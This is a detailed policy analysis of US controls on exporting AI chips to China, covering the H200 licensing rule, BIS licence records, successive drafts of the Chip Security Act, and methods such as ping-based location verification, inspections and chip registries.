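The H200 rule requires no reports after delivery, though BIS could fill much of this gap through the conditions of individual licences. Oddly, buyers in China, whom BIS has more reason to watch, can satisfy the rule by describing their plans, while the 2024 programme required trusted data centres in friendlier countries to report twice a year.

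### How much work BIS thought this would be

BIS estimated that the rule would bring 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. The same notice gives the normal time per application as 29.7 minutes, which would total 49.5 hours for 100 applications. Neither figure is believable for an application that has to cover a company's American sales, its factory capacity, the buyer's security and a list of the buyer's customers. BIS also used a standard 29.4 minutes for the data centre programme, whose applicants have to submit an entire cybersecurity plan.

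These estimates may be mostly boilerplate. BIS used forms that the White House budget office had already approved, so it could ask the new questions from the day it published the rule. But the low numbers left everyone outside BIS without a serious official estimate of what the information costs to produce. Officials would need that estimate to decide whether to ask for more.

### Licences granted and chips held up

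BIS granted licences much faster than chips reached China. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but had been "very few". This included chips sent to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

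The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20. In August 2026 the government let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200 deliveries, with officials deciding case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips each company had American permission to buy still had to stay outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

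Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

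The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips. It works out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At a more realistic $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the two sources may have been wrong. BIS should be able to find out from the export declarations.

A stockpile on this scale would also expose a gap in the information BIS collects. The exporter describes the physical security of the buyer's site, but that description may not cover a warehouse in Hong Kong where the chips are stored for months. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China under export controls. If the same buyer later moved its chips to Shenzhen for the same use, the move would probably not count as a reexport or an in-country transfer, and BIS might never receive a record of it.

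### What the licence files showed

Licence files are normally confidential, but ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give them to the chairs and senior minority members of certain congressional committees on request. The office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited this provision when he and Senator Warren demanded information about chip sales to China. On November 19, 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Mast had already taken a side on these sales, warning in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

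BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send to China, or about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If companies shipped every approved chip and kept to the 50 percent cap, they would have to sell at least 1.76 million chips of the same models in the United States. BIS has the figures to check this, but they are not public.

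All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to China's military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the 31 percent is a share of approved chips, and far fewer had been delivered. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

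The H200 rule excludes military users as the EAR define them but does not mention the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies, so BIS can approve a company on that list without breaking its own rule. In its defence, the Commerce Department said the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

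The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. If that is right, the application process partly worked, because it gave BIS the names of suspect intermediaries before any chips moved. It is unclear whether BIS staff had time to investigate them. Three people with knowledge of the approvals said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

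### How far BIS can rely on what applicants supply

Some of this information is reliable, because BIS can check American sales against company accounts and the laboratories are independent. The information about users is much less reliable, because it comes from the buyer through the seller, and both want the sale to go ahead. An exporter risks a penalty if it knowingly passes on a false statement, but probably not if it believes its customer, so it has little reason to investigate very hard.

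The larger problem is that only licence applicants supply any of this data, and smugglers do not apply. If BIS inspected every licensed buyer and found 1 percent of the chips missing, it could not infer that 1 percent of all exported chips were missing, because the buyers most likely to divert chips would not be in the sample. At the July hearing, a congressman pressed Kessler about Blackwell chips that Chinese companies may have obtained through smuggling or a loophole for their foreign subsidiaries. BIS had no application on file that would identify these companies. Kessler replied, according to AsiaOne, that companies without a licence for such chips should disclose the violation themselves.

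Licence records can help BIS find unlicensed chips if they list the serial numbers of the licensed ones. BIS could then look up an H200 found in Shenzhen and check whether it had gone there legally. Without serial numbers, legal sales may make smuggling easier to hide. Before 2026, any H200 in mainland China was suspicious. Now its owner can say it came from a licensed shipment, and BIS may struggle to prove otherwise.

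Once buyers have their chips, their main reason to cooperate is the hope of getting more. A data centre under the 2024 programme that plans to keep expanding therefore has a reason to file honest reports. Chinese buyers of the H200 had a similar reason while they expected further shipments, but it became much weaker in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to them.

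## The Chip Security Act: a proposed duty to verify where chips are

A buyer that expects no more chips has little reason to account for the ones it has. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI chips for data centres to have a means of showing that nobody had illegally diverted them to China or another embargoed country, even if their sale abroad required no licence. Revisions between May 2025 and June 2026 widened the group of companies that BIS could question, made the checks easier to satisfy, and replaced a duty to report diversion with one that BIS may choose to impose.

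### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Congressman Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on May 15, 2025. The House lists seven other sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats. A replacement text dated July 15, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), relaxed several requirements. In August, Huizenga drafted the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to attach the bill to that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon, but the attempt failed.

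The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Bill Huizenga's office. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, perhaps because the recorded vote came later in the day. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

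Huizenga rewrote the bill again as an amendment to the next defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. Its prospects were still uncertain in mid-November, when it was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved all three bills just before a hearing in early December at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

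On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill negotiated by the two chambers. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes this part of the bill as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote within days, but nobody has to comply with the requirements unless both chambers pass the bill and it becomes law.

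The negotiators may have changed the details. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said they had softened another of the three bills, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The June amendment is therefore a good but not certain guide to what the chip section would do.

The main differences between the four earlier versions are these:

| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026, committee | June 2026 amendment |
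|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a study |
| How a chip can comply | A mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company certifications, location signals or another way of verifying location | A mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion to a country of concern | The same, within the limits of the study's recommendations |
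| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | BIS must require them | BIS may require them |
| Better mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

### Which chips and which sales

The June amendment covers chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090, equally powerful products classified under other EAR headings such as encryption, and anything functionally equivalent. It excludes central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any product that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A powerful gaming card would therefore be exempt even if BIS restricts its sale to China. The May 2025 bill had no such exception; the July draft introduced it. The exception spares companies from tracking consumer goods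 but leaves smugglers a category of hardware that nobody is required to track.

The requirement applies when somebody exports a covered chip, reexports it, or transfers it within a foreign country, whether or not the transaction needs a licence. In the earlier example, the H200 server that went from Taiwan to Malaysia through Singapore would have needed a mechanism at every step, although none of those sales needed BIS's permission at the time. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and chips already installed abroad are exempt in practice until an owner sells or moves them.

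Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. For example, it might accept a yearly statement from an American cloud company with a data centre in Japan but insist on location signals from a new reseller in Malaysia. Companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design would be exempt, so Nvidia would have to comply but its Taiwanese foundry would not.

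### What counts as a chip security mechanism

In ordinary usage, a "chip security mechanism" would be something in the chip. The bill's definition is much wider. It covers any security mechanism that relies on software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or hardware, and also any "physical security mechanism". The June amendment gives four examples:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination.
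- Periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for.
- Ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server estimates how far away a chip is by exchanging signals with it.
- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

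The Commerce Department would choose among these verification methods, and one would be enough. If it chose audits alone, a chip with no tracking software could comply because someone had visited the building and counted it.

The May 2025 bill would have made it harder to rely on audits. It required each chip to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" before it went abroad. The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and added the first list of examples, including audits. A company can start counting servers before anyone writes secure tracking software, but an audit shows only where a chip was on one day. People disagreed about whether the software was feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", while Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives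 had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America.

The audit option also does not specify who carries out the audit, so a data centre might be able to count its own chips. It refers to the end user's "approved destination", but a sale that needs no licence has no approved destination. BIS would have to settle both points in its rule.

The conditions for relying on company statements are stricter. Commerce must find that the American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal closes a loophole that would let a company write off working chips as broken and sell them. The June amendment also lets other organisations make these statements if Commerce considers them reliable. But the conditions about control refer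 only to American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a Malaysian operator, for example, would have to prove.

By March 2026, the drafters had also narrowed what a mechanism must verify, from a chip's location to whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. A rough location is enough for this purpose, so less precise and less intrusive methods can qualify. But a chip could move from Malaysia to Thailand without permission and still pass, even though an unexpected move like this is often a sign that a chip is on its way to China.

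The narrower test also works poorly for chips that BIS has licensed for China. A transfer from a company in Beijing to a military institute there would not count, because the chips were already in a destination of concern. Yet when the committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

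### The timetable

The June amendment starts with a study. Commerce would consult chip companies, security experts and researchers, estimate costs, and recommend effective, affordable mechanisms. It would report to Congress within 210 days of the law's enactment, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. If the president signed the defence bill on December 20, 2026, the report would be due on July 18, 2027, the proposed rule on September 16 and the final rule on December 20. That would leave Commerce 95 days to collect and answer comments and finish the rule.

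The study matters because the requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" its recommendations. If Commerce recommends nothing stronger than yearly audits, the law would require nothing stronger. The committee's text instead required verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

Every version of the bill also requires the mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Read literally, this would exclude a method that becomes practical six months later, even though Commerce would still be writing its rule then.

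Commerce would later have to consider newer methods. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, it would assess whether to improve the mechanisms, how easily someone could tamper with them, and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It would then have up to two years to require any improvements, so the first might not be mandatory until December 2030. The May 2025 bill allowed one year for the assessment and two for the requirement. It also required Commerce to adopt any additional mechanism it had judged appropriate, whereas under the June amendment Commerce "may" do so.

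Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects to these delays in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because AI is advancing too quickly for them. Rehman also points out that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner if people pressed it to. That is right, but under the June amendment Commerce would have to finish the study first.

### The duty to report diversion

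The May 2025 bill would have required anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered chip to tell BIS promptly about credible information that the chip was not at the location in the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. This would have been a considerable change, because companies now mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose violations. But the duty applied only to holders of an authorisation, so a reseller in Singapore that had needed no licence probably would not have had to report anything.

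The committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, used a different trigger for reports. BIS's final rule would have to make companies report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a location.

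If a server in Malaysia stopped answering location signals, an exporter under the original duty could argue that the silence was not credible information, and wait. Under the March text, someone would have to find the server or fix the fault, and otherwise tell BIS. The March text would work much better against smuggling, because a smuggler is more likely to disconnect a tracker than to let it keep working in Shenzhen.

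The new trigger also misses some cases that the old one covered. Suppose a saleswoman hears from a customer that its servers now belong to a Chinese company, and the next audit is ten months away. The May 2025 bill would have required her employer to report this if it held a licence and the information was credible. Under the March text, the company could probably stay silent, because no mechanism has failed yet and nobody has tampered with one. A good rule would include both triggers.

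The June amendment weakened the duty much further by letting BIS decide whether to require reports. The March text called for a final rule "that includes a reporting requirement", while the June amendment calls for one "that may include" it. BIS could therefore require every exported chip to have a mechanism without requiring anyone to report when a mechanism fails. A company could keep the results of a bad audit to itself unless BIS asked for them. If BIS did require reports, it would have to decide who must file them, and the June amendment tells it to seek public comments on that question.

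### What BIS could do with the information

The June amendment would allow BIS to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. To fill this record, BIS could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, physical security or "oversight". Under the May 2025 bill, BIS could demand information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. In the example of the Malaysian server, the wider wording would cover Nvidia, the Taiwanese assembler, the Singapore distributor, the reseller and arguably the data centre.

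The register may be the most useful part of the bill. It would let BIS look up a chip found in Shenzhen and see who last had it. It could also help with buyers who hide their ownership, though only if BIS investigates the names in it. But the bill does not require BIS to create the register. Rehman argues that it should be mandatory, because the records would help both with enforcement now and with verifying any later treaty on AI. BIS could reasonably have some discretion over the details, since it would have to protect a database of where valuable chips are, but letting it keep no record at all is harder to justify.

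The information would get the same confidentiality protection as licence files, so a committee chairman could publish chip locations as Mast published the licensing records. The amendment would also require Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws restrict transferring data abroad, and to be flexible where those laws require it.

A violation of the new requirements would count as a violation of ECRA, so BIS could use its existing penalties.

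### Kill switches, geofencing and the waiver

The June amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same applies to any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality or "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity.

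The clause means that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not ban Commerce from requiring them. A separate clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under ECRA, and BIS could try to use them to require a kill switch. A chip company would then cite the first clause as evidence that Congress had not wanted one, and it might well persuade a court.

The original bill required Commerce to study ways of modifying the functionality of illegally acquired chips, as well as "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. The June amendment omits both. Dropping the study of chip modification should reassure foreign customers who worry that Washington could switch off their data centres. Workload verification was the only part of the original study that dealt directly with how people use a chip.

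The bill also protects manufacturers from having to redesign their products. The July draft ruled out directing Commerce to require any "hardware-based" location mechanism, while the June amendment rules out only those that need physical changes to the hardware. The change slightly helps BIS, which could now ask companies to use security features their chips already have.

Commerce could waive any of the requirements only if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips free of the same requirements. This would likely happen if customers abandoned Nvidia for Chinese chips that nobody tracks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, compared with seven days' notice in the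 July 2025 draft.

### What the bill adds to BIS's present powers

BIS could already do much of this under section 1754 of ECRA and through licence conditions. It could even act faster without the bill, because it would not have to do a 210-day study or issue a proposed rule first.

Most importantly, the Act would require BIS to act. BIS has had its powers over information since 2018, yet it did not even require the laboratories testing H200s for China to record serial numbers. Officials who are short of staff and under pressure to approve sales are unlikely to build a tracking system on their own initiative. Congress could also hold them to a legal deadline, although the June amendment would let them meet it with fairly weak measures.

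The bill would also largely settle whether BIS can require location checks in the chips themselves, at least for software and firmware. The requirement would cover sales that need no licence, where BIS cannot use licence conditions.

But the June amendment provides no money. If BIS chose audits, its few officers abroad could not carry them out, so it would have to rely on the companies or on auditors they pay. The amendment also gives BIS no new way to make a foreign company, such as the Singapore reseller, hand over its records.

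### What the bill leaves out

Rehman criticises the bill for calling only for "periodic" inspections. Announced audits have the same weakness as announced end-use checks, and Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to avoid it. BIS could still require random or short-notice audits, since the word "periodic" does not rule them out and the definition is open-ended enough to include them. But a chip company lobbying for scheduled yearly audits could fairly argue that the bill requires nothing more. BIS would also need the cooperation of the data centre, and usually of its government, to inspect without warning.

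Remote access is a larger omission. The first study in the June amendment covers mechanisms to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Under such a rule, a data centre in Malaysia could have flawless records while renting all its servers to Chinese companies. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the negotiated defence bill would separately make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The law would then require the kind of control that BIS adopted by rule in November.

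The June amendment to the bill also does not require Commerce to report to Congress how many chips failed a check, where they had last been or how many BIS later found. Commerce's reports would have to cover the mechanisms it plans to require, their costs, their weaknesses and directions for research. They would also have to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms, so a country that accepts tracking might get chips more easily. Congress could therefore be asked to relax the controls without the figures that would show whether tracking had worked.

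## How the location of an installed chip can be checked

An end-use check usually requires an officer on site. Ping-based location verification, one of the methods the Chip Security Act would accept, could check thousands of chips in a few minutes without anyone travelling. A trusted server measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and return, which gives the maximum distance between them. The result is approximate, and the chip has to be running and online. Inspections can cover some of the chips this method misses, but they cost more.

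### Timing a message to the chip

The method needs a "landmark" server at a known position and a chip that can prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explain that modern AI chips can already do this, because each one contains a unique cryptographic key. A check has four steps:

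1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

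The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply is useless. The signal has to travel out and back, which gives the formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends the chip a message and receives the reply 8 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km from the server. The division by 2 is needed because the signal travels there and back.

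A chip that answers a server's request in 8 milliseconds can be at most 800 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If these delays took up 3 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be within 500 km, but the server measures only the total time, so the limit stays at 800 km. Because traffic varies, the server can repeat the check and use the fastest reply.

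Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip in Shenzhen therefore could not reply to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds.

This guarantee holds only if the calculation assumes a speed that no signal can exceed. Signals through air or space travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who wanted to be certain would use that figure, which would raise the limit from 800 km to 1,200 km. Assuming typical internet speeds gives a tighter estimate but no guarantee, because some connections are faster.

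The key also has to stay in the chip, because a correct signature proves only that the reply came from something holding the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. But the tests were small, so it is too early to rely on this method for hundreds of thousands of chips.

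### Which borders the method can tell apart

Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit on the chip's distance from the server, so precision depends mostly on having a server nearby with a direct connection. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An extra delay of a third of a millisecond would add about that distance to the limit.

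Even an imprecise result can show that a chip in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, is not in China. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km, or 1,500 km using the higher speed. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The reply would not show which side of the strait between Singapore and Malaysia the chip was on, but that hardly matters to someone looking for chips in China.

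Confirming that a chip is not in China is much harder in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip's reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A chip that had never left Hanoi could fail this test because of a slow connection.

A slow reply therefore leaves open whether the chip is in China. IAPS thinks a feature for confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country is probably worth adding as soon as possible, but that finding a chip that could be anywhere still poses several unsolved problems.

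Using more servers can narrow the area where a chip could be. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds and to one in Kuala Lumpur within 3, it must be less than 400 km from the first and less than 300 km from the second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements in this way, over the internet or satellite links. Satellites might help users close to a restricted border, where the check must be unusually accurate, but those users would probably have to install antennas.

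### Inspecting chips in person, by post and by video

Inspectors can check chips that are not connected to the internet. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends its inventory, serial numbers and a map of its server racks. The inspector then compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with those BIS has. This assumes that BIS has the serial numbers, but it mostly records how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many are in the building.

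Replicas with copied serial numbers can fool an inspector who only reads the labels, which prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The inspector should at least check that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to power up a chip and have it sign a challenge, as in a ping check, though this takes longer. BIS has too few officers to do this widely, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, which it does not do now.

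In a mail-in inspection, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips, by an established courier, to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to produce them in time. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

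Avellar and Grunewald argue that recalling chips for checks would hardly disturb data centres, which already swap out broken ones. Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, and Avellar and Grunewald expect requests from BIS to add only a small fraction to this. That holds only if BIS asks for very few chips, because recalling one in a hundred each year would more than triple the number that staff have to remove. BIS could soften the effect by lending spare chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

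An auditor can check a data centre by video, which is cheaper than a visit. The data centre can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera around while the auditor gives directions. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor should make requests nobody could have prepared for, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to monitor nuclear material.

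The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspectors would have the same difficulty if they visited only the data centres that companies had told them about. They could find, for example, that 500 chips were missing from a building in Malaysia, but not where the chips were now.

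### Software, satellites and network clues

Data centre operators already use inventory software to list their chips and monitor their condition. Using these lists costs BIS almost nothing, but a dishonest operator could alter them.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than a ping. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at roughly 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But the receiver needs a clear satellite signal, which it may not get inside a data centre. It also calculates and reports its own position, and IAPS says the signal is cheap and easy to fake.

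Network-based location relies on nearby infrastructure such as mobile phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses. It can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but much of this infrastructure is insecure. IAPS thinks satellite and network methods are probably good enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught. But a smuggler may accept the risk, so IAPS advises against relying on these methods alone.

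### What the CSET study found

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed all these methods against four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if an outsider can confirm the result, accurate if the result is precise enough to reveal diversion, secure if a dishonest owner would find it hard to fake the result, and repeatable if officials can check again later. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

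| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Passed CSET's criteria? | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Cost and staff time | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | That the owner can produce chosen chips quickly | Replicas and swapped labels | No | High |
| Video inspection | Which chips appear on camera | Staged or generated video | No | Medium |
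| Inventory software | Which chips the operator lists | The operator controls the list | No | No rating |
| Satellite positioning | Position to within metres | Fake signals, poor reception indoors | No | No rating |
| Network-based location | Position to within a few hundred metres | Insecure infrastructure | No | No rating |
| Ping-based verification | Greatest possible distance from a server | The chip must be running and online | Yes | High |

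The two studies disagree most about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly as a visit, while acknowledging that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with the right label. CSET treats weak security as disqualifying. Embassy staff could probably overcome much of this weakness by installing the chip in a server and having it sign a cryptographic challenge, but they would need to run a small laboratory to do so.

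To compare the costs of the two methods that passed, Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

This is stronger evidence than an average, because pings could do better on average even if inspections did better in many scenarios. The result is plausible because checking another thousand chips costs very little once the servers are running, while inspectors have to travel to every new site. But running 10 million scenarios cannot test an assumption that they all share. The comparison is also per dollar, so it doesn't show that pings would find most of the smuggled chips.

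According to Feldgoise, ping-based verification has "serious limitations". The added trouble and expense could deter some smugglers, but nobody can know how many. The main benefit would be leads for investigators, who could then send an inspector to the site. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. That would be stricter than the June amendment to the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department could also accept a trusted company's statement that it still has its chips.

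### What it would cost, and how soon it could start

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for ping-based verification would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. If the servers covered a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Even the higher annual server cost is less than 3 percent of the $450 million that BIS has requested for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to set up the servers.

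The 2024 IAPS report put the entire cost at under $1 million for several years. The newer estimate may be based on more servers or better-protected ones, and it is safer for planning. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail a check, which could easily become the largest expense.

Avellar and Grunewald think this could all be in place within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible, but gives a timeline of two to four years. The longer estimate may reflect the harder problem of verifying a treaty between governments, where the system would have to withstand cheating by a state with far more resources than most chip smugglers. The two estimates would be consistent if a basic system took a year and a secure one followed some years later.

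### A registry of chips and owners

A ping can show that a particular chip is within 800 km of Singapore, but BIS would need a registry like the one the Chip Security Act would allow to know whether the chip should be there. The version IAPS proposes would list each chip's serial number or other identifier, its buyer, and the country or site where it is in use.

Mobile phones already have a similar system. Every phone has a unique number, which it sends when it joins a network. If the owner has reported the phone stolen, the network can find the number on a list and refuse to connect the phone.

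A registry would be most useful for chips that do not reply, because without one nobody would notice that their replies were missing. If the registry listed 2,000 chips for a data centre in Johor and only 1,700 replied, BIS would know which 300 to ask about and whom to ask. It could also use the registry to choose chips for mail-in inspections.

Keeping the registry up to date would be the hard part. Nvidia could supply the first entries from its own records, but after that each reseller would have to report who bought the chips. Avellar and Grunewald accept that covering sales between foreign countries would require help from resellers and governments that may not give it. The reseller in Singapore that is ready to disappear would be as much of a problem for the registry as it is for BIS today, but pings would reveal the problem sooner, because diverted chips would never reply from their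 registered location.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has already released free software, Fleet Intelligence, that can help check a chip's location. The company announced it in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. It uses server data and communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that customers can use it to see their chips around the world, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically.

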